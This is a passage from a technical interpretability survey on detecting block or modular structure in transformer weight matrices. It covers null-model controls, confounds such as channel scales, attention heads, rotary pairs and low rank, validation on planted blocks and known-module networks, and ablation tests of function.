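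The groups varied greatly in size. In the unpruned model, 20% of the groups each contained less than 1% of the graph's nodes, and in two pruned models about 40% did. Together these small groups held at most 1.5% of the nodes, so a count of 12 groups greatly overstates how finely the method divided the network.

### Controls for the published language-model heatmaps

The controls that Liu and colleagues recommend are:

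- Gaussian matrices of the same size;
- matrices with the same singular values and random singular vectors;
- trained weights with randomly permuted channels;
- untrained networks;
- matrices whose singular vectors have been randomly rotated.

They also say that a complete report should show whether the trained matrices exceed these controls, but they give no control results in their empirical section. The heatmaps for Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B therefore show what the procedure finds in trained weights, but not how much of it the procedure would also find in random ones.

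In a different check, the researchers kept more singular modes and the block patterns looked similar. They take this as evidence that the patterns don't depend on one cutoff. It is weak evidence against chance, because the larger set of modes includes all of the smaller one, so rows that are similar by chance in the shared modes can stay together in both heatmaps.

The list leaves out shuffled entries, matched row and column scales, and instructions for permuting the channels. Permuting whole rows and columns of the finished interface matrix would test nothing. For these heatmaps, the most informative additions would be a null that mismatches the channels between the two layers and another that preserves the energy of every row and column.

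## Ordinary causes of block patterns

Blocks that are stronger than those in a random matrix reflect real structure in the trained weights, but they don't necessarily perform different functions. Strong channels, the layout of the attention heads and nearly identical rows can all produce blocks. Each of these causes has a typical appearance in the heatmap and a check that can identify it.

### Unequal channel scales

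Suppose the entries in a tenth of the columns are three times as large as the rest. Each large column has nine times the energy of an ordinary one, so together they hold 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units, the same as the other nine tenths. If a group's active columns have to cover half of its energy, the same tenth is active for every group. The diagonal of the block-energy matrix is then about 0.5, five times what an even spread would give. But the off-diagonal entries are also about 0.5, and the heatmap shows vertical stripes across all the groups.

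Liu and colleagues count how many row groups use each active column and call the shared columns hubs. When unequal column scales cause the pattern, nearly every active column is a hub.

Unequal row scales are harder to spot. If one of 16 rows of Gaussian noise is ten times as large as the others, it holds 100/115, or 87%, of the group's energy and largely determines which columns are active. The most active eighth of the columns then holds about 45% of the group's energy, compared with 21% when the rows have equal scales. Other groups' columns still hold only an eighth of this group's energy, so the table looks the same as it would with real blocks. Scaling every row to the same length before measuring removes the effect.

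When rows and columns both vary in strength, sorting them by strength produces a bright corner. If a tenth of the rows and a tenth of the columns are three times as large as the rest, the cells where they intersect make up 1% of the matrix and hold 25% of its energy. Modularity Q is 0 for this grouping because it subtracts the energy expected from the row and column totals.

Li, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBITS*, produced such a corner with a different quantity. They estimated how much a language model's loss changes when a weight is rounded to a few bits. For the weight in row i and column j, the estimate is

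$$s_{ij}=|g_i|\,|x_j|\,|\Delta W_{ij}|,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at the output, $x_j$ the input activation and $\Delta W_{ij}$ the rounding error. In Gemma2-9B the sensitive weights lay in a few rows and columns scattered across each matrix, and sorting both moved them to the top left. The corner comes mainly from the row and column factors, so it doesn't show that particular outputs belong with particular inputs.

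#### The balanced core

One can divide the scales out and measure what is left. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, writes a weight matrix as

$$W=s\,D_r\,Z\,D_c .$$

Here s is the root-mean-square size of all the entries, and the diagonal matrices $D_r$ and $D_c$ contain a positive scale factor for each row and each column, respectively. Z is the balanced core, in which every row and every column has a root-mean-square size of 1. You can find Z by rescaling the rows, then the columns, and repeating until both conditions hold.

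The small matrix from the first section shows what balancing does. Multiply its first column by 3:

| | Input 1 | Input 4 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs 2 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

It now takes inputs 1, 2 and 3 to reach the threshold of 90% of the energy in outputs 2 and 4. Outputs 1 and 3 have 90% of their energy in the same three columns, so the two groups appear to overlap heavily. Balancing recovers the original matrix divided by √5, and the two blocks reappear. Unequal scales can therefore hide real blocks as well as create false ones.

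Ding's main experiments used six-layer models with 70 million parameters, built like LLaMA and trained on Wikipedia text. Some started from Gaussian weights and others from Laplace or uniform ones. In the Laplace and uniform groups, the sizes of the core's entries began about 40% away from those of a Gaussian matrix, in opposite directions. After 30,000 training steps, the entry sizes in all three groups were within 0.26% of the Gaussian values, up to the 99th percentile. Since the cores started different, balancing alone can't explain why they ended up alike. In public Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the typical shape of the distribution was also close to Gaussian once the scales were removed.

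The scales varied moderately. In a set of shorter runs, Ding measured the standard deviation of the logarithm of channel size at four points between steps 800 and 5,000. Ding expected the main variation to be across rows in query, key, gate and up matrices, which would give horizontal stripes, and across columns in output and down matrices. Measured that way and pooled over the four points, the median standard deviation for each type of matrix was between 0.13 and 0.20. If the scales were log-normal, the strongest tenth of the channels would hold 15% to 19% of the energy, far less than the half in the example above.

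A Gaussian-looking core can still have blocks, because the result concerns the sizes of the entries, not their positions. The small matrix has 90 arrangements with equal row and column energies. All are balanced and contain the same numbers, but only 18 have perfect blocks.

The result does make very strong blocks less likely. Suppose eight equal diagonal blocks contained an eighth of the entries but a quarter of the energy. If the entries were Gaussian both inside and outside the blocks, the 99th percentile of entry size would be about 5% higher than in a plain Gaussian matrix. To be consistent with the result, blocks that strong would need entries with some other distribution, or would have to be confined to a few of the matrices that Ding's comparison combined.

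The natural check is to run the full block search on both W and Z. The scales produced any blocks that appear only in W and hid any that appear only in Z. Blocks that appear in both also depend on the arrangement of the weights. One can balance a finished interface matrix in the same way.

Balancing makes very weak channels, which occur in some trained models, as prominent as strong ones. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, traced an excess of small weights in one early MLP layer of a Qwen model largely to neurons whose weights were all suppressed. Balancing such a layer would amplify any noise in those neurons, so the search is worth repeating without them.

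#### Whether the scales matter to the model

Removing the scales helps test how the weights are arranged, but the model may still depend on the scales. Ding tested this on three pairs of matrices that share channels, in one trained 70-million-parameter model. Multiplying a shared channel's weights by a factor in one matrix and dividing its weights by the same factor in the other left the computation unchanged, and the loss changed by only about 10⁻⁷.

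Ding then evened out the channels' combined strength across the two matrices, while preserving each matrix's total energy and balanced core. This raised the loss on two samples of training text:

| Pair of matrices | Loss increase, in nats per token | Cost compared with a random change to the scales, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.14–0.16 | 3.2–3.3 times |
| Value and output | 0.07–0.08 | 1.4–1.6 times |
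| Up and down | 0.01–0.02 | 2.0–3.1 times |

For the query and key matrices, evening out only the strongest tenth of the channels produced about 80% of the full effect. These results come from one model, but they show that a stripe can matter a great deal to the computation without separating one group from another. If every group relies on the same strong channels, those channels are evidence of sharing between the groups.

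### Attention heads and shared keys

The rows of a query, key or value matrix come in consecutive runs, one for each head. If rows in the same head have large weights in similar columns, a search for blocks may simply find the heads. The groups then have equal sizes and boundaries at multiples of the head dimension, often 64 or 128, and the pattern may be visible before any reordering. The heads may well do different jobs, but the search has only recovered boundaries set by the architecture.

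The adjusted Rand index between the groups and the head labels measures how closely the groups match the attention heads. Groups that subdivide a head, or combine rows from several heads, would be new information.

Some matrices also have blocks by construction. Multiplying the full query matrix by the transposed key matrix gives a table of query channels against key channels. The model uses only the entries whose two channels belong to the same head. Setting the others to zero produces perfect diagonal blocks for any weights, even random ones.

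Many recent models share keys and values between heads. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, for example, each key head serves four query heads. Software may repeat each key head four times to match the number of query heads, and clustering the expanded matrix then finds sets of identical rows. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its statistics for DeepSeek-V2-Lite include such copies, with each rotary key repeated 16 times because 16 queries use it. Clustering the stored matrix, before any copying, avoids the problem.

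The way weights are stored can also produce misleading blocks. Pythia stores its query, key and value weights in one matrix, so a search for blocks in that matrix may separate the three types of row. Splitting the matrix by type before clustering avoids this.

### Rotary frequency pairs

Rotary position encoding treats a head's coordinates as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) writes the rotation as a matrix. At position m, it turns the values (x, y) of pair i into

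$$(x\cos\alpha-y\sin\alpha,\;\;x\sin\alpha+y\cos\alpha),\qquad \alpha=m\theta_i .$$

The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each pair has its own frequency $\theta_i$. High-frequency pairs respond to small changes in distance, while low-frequency pairs hardly change from one token to the next.

Models don't use all rotary frequencies equally. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) measured the average size of each pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B and found that the model mostly used low frequencies. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) reports concentrated large entries in the queries and keys of every rotary model it examined, but no regular pattern in the value vectors, which aren't rotated. Both studies measured activations, so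 they don't by themselves show that the weights are unequal.

Ding's reassignment experiment links frequency to the weights. It compared models trained from the same initial weights on the same data, but with the same frequencies assigned to different rows. In the pair of runs Ding shows in detail, the changes in row scale had correlations of only 0.01 for queries and 0.06 for keys when matched by row, but 0.98 for both when matched by frequency. Matching by frequency had an advantage in all six layers for each of three random seeds, but no consistent advantage for the value matrices.

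*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) proposes that the gradient for a given frequency reaches only the rows assigned to it, so the rows for a frequency that becomes useful early grow quickly. This can't be the whole explanation for unequal rows, because query and key rows also became unequal in one model that Ding trained without positional encoding. The pattern in that model mainly followed the heads.

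This cause produces horizontal stripes in the heatmap at the same places in every head. The strong rows need not be adjacent. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that its four models pair coordinate j with coordinate j + d/2, where d is the head size. In a head with 128 rows, numbered from 0, the eight slowest pairs therefore occupy rows 56–63 and 120–127. A grouping rule that depends on row norm, such as balanced k-means, may put these rows from all the heads into one group. One can check for this by labeling each row by its frequency, comparing the labels with the groups, and running the same search on the value matrix.

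Blocks that separate the two rows of a pair mean little, because rotating the pair can remove them without changing the attention scores, as long as the matching key rows rotate by the same angle. For example, the rows of a pair in the query matrix might be (2, 0) and (0, 2), which look like two small blocks. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41), with each row's energy split evenly between the columns. The pair's combined energy in each column is 4 before and after the rotation, so adding the two rows' energies column by column gives a measurement that doesn't depend on the angle.

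### A few dominant channels

A single channel can shape the whole pattern. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, one column whose entries are 64 times as large as the rest holds half the energy. That column appears as a thin vertical line, which is easy to miss in a large heatmap.

The large column can also determine how the rows cluster. Suppose all the entries have random signs. Two rows with the same sign in the large column have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and two rows with opposite signs have about −0.5. Two-group clustering therefore divides the rows by their sign in that column. A heatmap that shows signs by colour will have a column that changes colour at the boundary between the groups, even though the column is large in both. Removing that column and clustering again shows whether any other column supports the division.

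Interface matrices can have dominant columns too. Ding cites a finding by Saponati and colleagues (2025) that training a model to predict the next token produces unusually strong columns in the query–key product. Balancing reduces whole columns like these. It works less well on a single very large entry, which can still dominate its row. The search should therefore also be repeated with the largest entries capped.

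#### The precedent in layer-similarity maps

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied the bright squares that appear in similarity maps between the layers of large image networks. These blocks came from a dominant component.

The similarity measure, linear centred kernel alignment, gives most weight to the strongest components of the activations. For two layers with components $u_i$ and $v_j$, which account for variances $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, it is

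$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

Suppose the two layers share one component that holds half of each layer's variance, and the other half is spread equally over 50 components that the layers do not share. Their similarity is then 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98, even though half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer.

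Nguyen and colleagues traced the shared component to a small number of images with similar backgrounds. The backgrounds were blue in one network and white in another with the same architecture but a different random seed. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values on the component removed the squares in all three networks they tested of one type, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them. Plain images of the background colour produced even larger activations than the original photographs.

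The squares were a real property of the networks, but they reflected the response to a few images rather than a general similarity between layers. These maps compare activations, so the finding doesn't explain blocks in transformer weights. However, the test used there, removing the strongest component and checking whether the pattern remains, can be adapted to weights by subtracting the strongest singular mode, or the few strongest, and repeating the search. In the small matrix, the blocks remain after the strongest mode is subtracted because they lie in the second mode.

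### Near-duplicate rows and low rank

Rows that are nearly identical always cluster together and share their active columns, so they form a block of similar horizontal lines in the heatmap. If each row holds one neuron's input weights, the block contains redundant copies of one detector rather than different neurons with related functions.

Duplicate rows can also make noise look like a block, even on held-out rows. Suppose a group of 16 noise rows consists of eight pairs of copies, and each half of the group gets one copy from each pair. The best eighth of the columns, chosen using the first half, will then have a share of about 0.25 in the second half, compared with 0.125 for independent noise. Merging the copies into one row before splitting the group removes this error. A cosine similarity close to 1 between a row and its nearest neighbour is a warning sign of duplicates.

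Low rank causes a more gradual version of the same problem. If a few modes hold nearly all the energy, each row is a mixture of the same few patterns, so many rows look alike. With just one mode, all the rows are multiples of a single row. The heatmap of energies then shows a grid of stripes, and cosine clustering can separate the rows only by sign.

Two equal modes can produce convincing blocks. Let the columns of an interface matrix stand for the modes, and let row r have the entries cos φ and sin φ, with the angle φ spread evenly around the circle. There are no groups, because the rows vary continuously. But if each row joins the mode in which it has more energy, the average share on the diagonal is

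$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\approx0.82,$$

and the off-diagonal share is 0.18. Plotting each row's share separately exposes the continuum, since real groups would leave a gap near 0.5 and these rows don't. A null model with the same singular values and random singular vectors gives the same 0.82, so it also exposes the cause.

Low rank is common in attention for two reasons. First, the architecture limits it. A head with 128 coordinates has query–key and value–output products of rank at most 128, even when those products have 4,096 rows and columns. Second, weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights during training. Ding cites a proof by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) that, once training has settled, penalising the two factors of such a product this way is equivalent to penalising the sum of the product's singular values. This pushes small singular values towards zero.

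Matched channel scales can concentrate the product's energy further. In Ding's models, the scales of the value rows and the matching output columns correlated at 0.95 to 0.96 after 30,000 steps. A channel that is strong in one matrix is therefore usually strong in the other, so multiplying the two widens the gap between strong and weak channels.

### Reordering to make pruning easier

Engineers also reorder channels to make models smaller or faster, without claiming that the resulting groups have separate functions. *SparseByteNN* (2023) gives a small example in which half of a matrix is pruned in 2-by-2 blocks. In the original order, the absolute values of the remaining weights sum to 57. Reordering the rows and columns before pruning raises the sum to 70 because it groups large weights into the same blocks. Before pruning, the network computes the same function in either order.

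The best order of input channels depends on the pruning pattern. A common pattern, 2:4 sparsity, removes two of every four consecutive weights in a row because some graphics processors can skip them efficiently. If a row's weights are 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, pruning keeps 9 and 8 from the first four and two of the ones from the second, for a total of 19. Spreading out the large weights, as in 9, 8, 1, 1, 7, 6, 1, 1, keeps all four of them, for a total of 30. *EGGS-PTP* (2025) does this by ranking the input channels by importance and assigning them to the pruning groups in turn. The same weights can therefore look clustered or evenly spread, depending on why the channels were reordered.

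Anyone searching for a favourable order has many to choose from. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *PermLLM* that 16 input channels can be divided into groups of four in about 2.6 million ways, and language models have thousands of channels. In *Learnable Permutation for Structured Sparsity on Transformer Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a procedure to find good orders because most earlier methods had to rely on greedy or approximate searches.

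Reordering a matrix to raise the share of energy inside its blocks does not guarantee that the blocks alone will reproduce the matrix's outputs more accurately, because that share is computed from the weights. Earlier pruning methods had a similar problem. They chose the order that preserved the most weight importance, but Zou and colleagues show a small matrix for which that order makes the pruned output less accurate than no reordering at all. Their method instead learns the order by comparing the outputs of the pruned and original models.

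## Checking the method on networks with known modules

A search that finds no blocks in random matrices may be unable to find any blocks. Comparisons with chance measure how often the search finds blocks that aren't there. To measure how often it misses real ones, we need matrices whose groups of rows and columns are known. We can make these by adding blocks to noise. Trained networks with partly known modules are a more realistic test, but it is harder to say which rows and columns belong together in them.

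### Planting blocks in noise

The noise should resemble the matrices under study, so a null copy of a trained matrix is a better starting point than Gaussian noise. The test then runs as follows:

1. Assign the rows and columns to k groups and keep the labels.
2. Multiply the entries in each group's own block by a factor c.
3. Shuffle the rows and the columns at random.
4. Run the whole search with the settings used on the trained matrix.
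5. Compare the groups it finds with the labels.
6. Repeat for several values of c, with new noise and new labels each time.

With k equal groups in even noise, a group's own columns hold on average

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+k-1}$$

of its energy. For eight groups this is 12.5% at c = 1 (no blocks), 30% at c = 1.73 and 50% at c = 2.65. Reaching 90% takes c = 7.94. The groups are equal in size, so every row has the same expected energy and so does every column, and strong channels can't give the answer away.

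Two rows of the same planted group have large entries in the same columns but independent signs, so their cosine similarity averages 0 unless one squares the entries first. With eight groups, 512 columns and a 30% share in Gaussian noise, the squared entries of two rows in the same group have a correlation of about 0.10, while the correlation between unrelated rows has a standard deviation of 0.044. A row's correlation with the true average profile of its group is about 0.31, seven standard deviations above chance. Nearly every row therefore goes to the correct group once the centres are roughly right, and the hard part is finding good starting centres.

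The test should also include blocks whose rows share a pattern. If the extra energy in each block comes from adding one random row to all of the group's rows, the same 30% share gives a cosine similarity of 0.20 within groups. A cosine method can pass this version and fail the one without a shared pattern, so reporting only one result would overstate or understate what the method can do.

The results form a curve of recovery against block strength. If a search reliably recovers blocks with a 30% share but finds nothing in a trained matrix, blocks of that kind and strength are probably absent, though weaker ones may exist. Good recovery shows that the method would detect such blocks if they were there, but it doesn't make it any more likely that ordinary language models contain them.

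### The adjusted Rand index

Group numbers are arbitrary, so one cannot simply count the rows whose found label equals the planted one. The adjusted Rand index, mentioned earlier, compares pairs of rows instead. Let A be the number of pairs that are together in the planted grouping, B the number together in the found grouping, S the number together in both, and N the number of all pairs. If the group sizes stay fixed and the rows fall into groups at random, the expected value of S is AB/N. The index is

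$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N}.$$

Suppose eight rows have planted groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and the search returns {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}. Each grouping puts 12 of the 28 pairs of rows in the same group. Six pairs are together in both groupings, compared with 12 × 12/28 = 5.14 expected by chance. The index is (6 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = 0.125, even though six of the eight rows are in the right group.

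The index differs from the percentage of rows placed correctly. For two large equal groups, placing a fraction p of each group's rows correctly gives an index of about (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% and 0.25 at 75%. The index can fall slightly below 0 when agreement is worse than chance.

The two groupings can have different numbers of groups. If the search splits the eight rows into {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, then S and B are both 4 and the index is 0.36. In this example, dividing a real group lowers the index less than mixing two groups does. The column groups need a separate measure. Because active column sets can overlap, it is simpler to report the fraction of each group's planted columns that the search found and the number of other columns it added.

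### Shuffled and rotated blocks

Shuffling the channels doesn't change which rows are similar, so clustering can still recover the same groups. If shuffling makes the result worse by more than it varies between random starts, some step in the method depends on channel order.

A rotation replaces each channel with a mixture of many channels. Its effect on the search depends on whether one rotates the inputs or the outputs. Rotating the inputs turns W into WRᵀ, and WRᵀRWᵀ = WWᵀ, so the cosine similarities between rows don't change. The table gives the expected outcome for planted blocks whose rows share a pattern.

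| Change to the matrix | Row groups from cosine clustering | Active columns |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns shuffled | found | found |
| Inputs rotated | found | lost |
| Inputs and outputs rotated | lost | lost |

No improvement to the search can help in the last case. If both rotations are uniformly random, the distribution of the rotated matrix depends only on the original's singular values. For example, a matrix with a two-by-two block of threes, a two-by-two block of twos and zeros elsewhere has singular values 6, 4, 0 and 0. A matrix whose rows alternate between (3, 2, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0, 0) has the same singular values, but every row has the same energy in the same two columns. After random rotations of both sides, no method that uses only the weights can tell which of the two matrices had blocks.

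The rotated version is still worth running as a control. The index should be close to 0 when both sides have been mixed, and a clearly positive index would mean that information about the labels has leaked into the search. The control also shows that a negative result on a residual-stream side doesn't rule out groups there, because the free rotation described earlier could hide them.

### Small transformers with readable blocks

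Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained attention-only transformers without a softmax to fill in a missing part of a matrix. Each input was a 20-by-20 matrix of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\B&D\end{pmatrix},$$

where A was 18 by 18 and the model had to predict the 2-by-2 corner D. The first 18 coordinates of every token therefore held complete columns, and the last two held the columns with the gap.

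In the basic version of the model, the query–key and value–output products both became approximately diagonal. The query–key product had one value on the first 18 coordinates and zeros on the last two, while the value–output product had one value on the first 18 and another on the last two. These blocks correspond to steps of an algorithm. The query–key product compares tokens using only the complete columns. The value–output product then uses its first value to update A, bringing A's singular values closer together, and its second to build up the prediction of D. The researchers simplified the weights, checked that this didn't hurt performance, and wrote down the resulting algorithm. Its layer-by-layer activations differed from the transformer's by a mean squared error of less than 0.0006.

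A block search would still fail on these matrices. In a multiple of the identity, each row has all its energy in a column that no other row uses, so a search for shared columns would return 20 groups of one row each. That grouping has an adjusted Rand index of exactly 0 against the split into 18 and 2. The split was easy to see because the researchers knew which coordinates held which data and the diagonal values differed.

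A second version of the model is a better test case. The researchers limited the rank of the attention matrices to 5 instead of 18, and the 18-by-18 block became a dense matrix resembling SSᵀ, where S is a random 18-by-5 matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. If the match were exact, a row would have on average about 28% of its energy on the diagonal and the rest in the other 17 columns. The rows would then share columns, although the block has no visible order inside it.

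The third version spread the data over several machines, with one attention head per machine. Some of its blocks were built in, because the researchers set each query and key matrix to zero outside one machine's part. The value–output products could connect any of the machines, but after training they passed along only the incomplete columns, although nothing penalised sending more.

#### Blocks that symmetry makes visible

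The in-context classification models described earlier have a different layout. Each token holds seven feature coordinates and three label coordinates. When Lutz and colleagues forced every layer to work under random permutations of the features and of the labels, the attention products came close to the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha I_7&0\\0&\gamma\left(I_3-\tfrac13\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)\end{pmatrix}.$$

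In the query–key product, α weights the similarity between two examples' features and γ weights the agreement between their labels. In the value–output product, the feature block moves the features towards a weighted average of the examples, and the label block does the same for the labels.

The symmetry accounts for much of this pattern. A matrix that commutes with every such permutation has only six free numbers: a diagonal value and an off-diagonal value for the feature block, the same for the label block, and one constant for each of the two blocks that connect features with labels. Symmetry doesn't require those connecting blocks to be zero. The researchers set them to zero in the simplified form they fitted, and the evidence for this choice is that an algorithm using only that form still matched the outputs of the transformers trained without the constraint fairly well, with an R² of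 about 0.9. The same structure appeared when they trained on related tasks, including one in which 30% of the labels were wrong.

Cosine clustering would miss these groups as well. The feature rows are perpendicular, and any two label rows have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Squaring the entries raises the similarity between label rows to 0.5 but leaves the similarity between feature rows at 0.

#### A single block away from the diagonal

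Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, trained two-layer attention-only models to undo a shuffle. The input contained ten rows describing a permutation, followed by ten rows of shuffled data. With a causal mask, which stops each token from using later ones, the error was about 2.5, no better than guessing. Without the mask, the error fell to about 0.00015.

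In the unmasked model, the first attention layer had a 30-by-30 matrix, with ten coordinates for a token's content and twenty for its position. Nearly all the matrix's weight was in one 10-by-10 block, which was a multiple of the identity. This block linked each row of the permutation to the data row with the same number, so attention could copy one next to the other.

The block is visible because each layer in this architecture appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so every part of the input and every layer's output keeps its own coordinates. An ordinary transformer can express the same functions, but it could store the parts along directions that each combine several channels.

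The researchers had also written a solution by hand for their proof. It has a block of the same size in the mirror-image position, linking data rows to permutation rows. Both solutions work, so knowing the task doesn't determine the right blocks. A test that accepted only the hand-written solution's blocks would reject a correct reading of the trained weights.

### A network trained on four separate functions

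A task can also be designed so that modules are a natural solution. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a feed-forward network, not a transformer, with four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Output i had to equal a random nonlinear function of input i alone. Four separate channels would solve this task, but so would a network that mixes the inputs and separates them again at the end.

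During training the researchers added noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance

$$\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha},\qquad \sigma=0.1.$$

To detect groups, they took the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, scaled that vector to length 1, and computed the matrix S of cosine similarities between every pair of neurons in a layer. They then found the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums. If four groups share no inputs, a vector that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so four eigenvalues are 0. The others should be near 1, so the number of eigenvalues below the largest gap gives the number of groups.

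Noise of constant size (α = 0) produced no clear groups. Noise that grew with the activation (α = 1 or 2) produced four. The reason is that noise adds an expected error of roughly

$$\sigma^2\sum W_{ij}^2|h_j|^{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0 this is ordinary weight decay, which does not change when the neurons' coordinates rotate, so mixing the inputs does not increase it. A penalty on the product of squared weights and squared activations also produced four groups, without any noise. A linear network trained on a simpler version of the task did not form groups even at α = 2.

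The most useful check for a detector came from tasks that require some mixing, because the measured number of groups changed at the layer where the task required it. The researchers rotated two of the four factors by 45 degrees, either before or after the nonlinear functions. When the rotation came before, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When it came after, the first three layers had four groups and only the final layer mixed them.

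Stronger noise made the groups clearer but raised the test error, and σ = 0.1 came close to balancing the two effects. The number of training examples needed for groups to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

The number of groups matches the number of functions in the task, four, but Qian and colleagues did not compare the outputs of these emergent groups with the four functions. They made that comparison in networks they had built with separate modules, followed by three fully connected layers. When the modules were only one layer deep, the later layers did part of the nonlinear computation. When the modules had two or more layers, their outputs matched the four functions up to scale and offset. Another design also had the correct modules built in and was trained on half of a two-dimensional Gaussian function. In about two or three of its 20 runs, the modules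 learned functions that differed from the expected ones but fitted the training data equally well.

### Training for sparse or local connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of their weights at zero. After each optimizer step, they set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero, keeping about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple prediction tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with similar pretraining loss.

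The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the models harder to interpret.

A circuit can be readable without forming a block. One circuit determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Another circuit, which counts bracket depth, uses six channels with 283 connections. A search for groups with dense connections inside them and weak connections between them would not be expected to find either circuit, so missing them would not be a fault.

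*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, unlike those in the dense model Pythia-70m. This result also concerns single connections, not groups of them.

Sparsity alone can improve a grouping score, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* found for networks trained on random data. A planted-block test for sparse models should therefore start from sparse noise.

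Other methods reward groups directly. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space. Their method, as described in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), penalizes absolute weights and long connections, and swaps neurons. Modules then appear in the layout without any reordering. Shuffling the neurons and checking whether a block search recovers the layout would be a good test. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to networks trained by reinforcement learning. For small MLPs, Filan and colleagues found that training for clearer groups reduced accuracy only a little, a much smaller loss than for weight-sparse transformers.

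### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The architecture determines which neurons belong to each expert, so one could stack the up matrices of a layer's experts, shuffle the neurons, and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the groups the method finds with the experts.

A high score would show that neurons in the same expert have similar input weights. A low score could mean either that the search missed a difference between the experts or that their input weights don't contain one. The second is possible because all the experts read the same residual stream and the router separates them by choosing which ones run, so their large weights don't have to be in different columns.

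An expert's boundary doesn't show what the expert does either. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts often specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than whole subjects. In some models for combined data such as text and images, designers assign each expert a role, but *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) points out that experts with different roles may still learn highly overlapping representations. Some experts can also be more specialised than others. In toy models with ten experts, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts with more features of their own were generally used less on arbitrary inputs and more when those features were present.

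Some kinds of training make it clearer which groups the method should find. *EMO* (2026) describes a model in which all the tokens of a document share a pool of experts during pretraining. Sets of experts came to match subject areas, and the full model reportedly performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models. Whole experts are the natural units for a test on this model. One could group them by their weights and compare the groups with the sets of experts the model uses for documents on each subject.

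*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) goes further and trains one expert for each domain before combining them. Each added domain increases the number of parameters and the compute needed to run the model. Every expert's training history is known, but the method also has to adapt layers that the domains share. Some of what the model learns from a domain can therefore lie outside that domain's expert, where a test based on the expert boundaries would miss it.

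## Testing whether the blocks do separate jobs

Energy depends only on the weights, so measuring it can't show what a group of channels does. Finding that out requires running the model on text. The best evidence comes from removing the group and seeing which abilities get worse.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is whether neurons in the same group are active together. It involves running the model on many texts and checking whether the activations of neurons are more correlated within groups than between them. A positive result is almost guaranteed if the groups came from clustering the neurons' input weights by cosine similarity. When the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between two neurons' weighted input sums equals the cosine similarity of their input weights, which is what the clustering maximised. The test is more informative for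 neurons that have large weights on the same inputs but with unrelated signs, because their weights don't guarantee a positive result.

A group of neurons that responds to one kind of input, such as French text or computer code, is better evidence of a separate job. Almost any large set of neurons carries some information about the type of text, so the group's activity has to predict the type of new texts better than the activity of random groups does. Even then, the model may not use that activity, so a group can be active on French text without helping the model write French.

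Ablation tests whether the model needs the group. One removes the group and checks whether one ability suffers more than the others. The strongest test compares two groups that have opposite patterns of harm. Suppose group A seems to help a model close brackets and group B seems to help it translate French. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Invented accuracies | Closing brackets | Translating French |
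|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 90% | 80% |
| Group A removed | 60% | 76% |
| Group B removed | 84% | 52% |
| Matched random group removed (average) | 83% | 75% |
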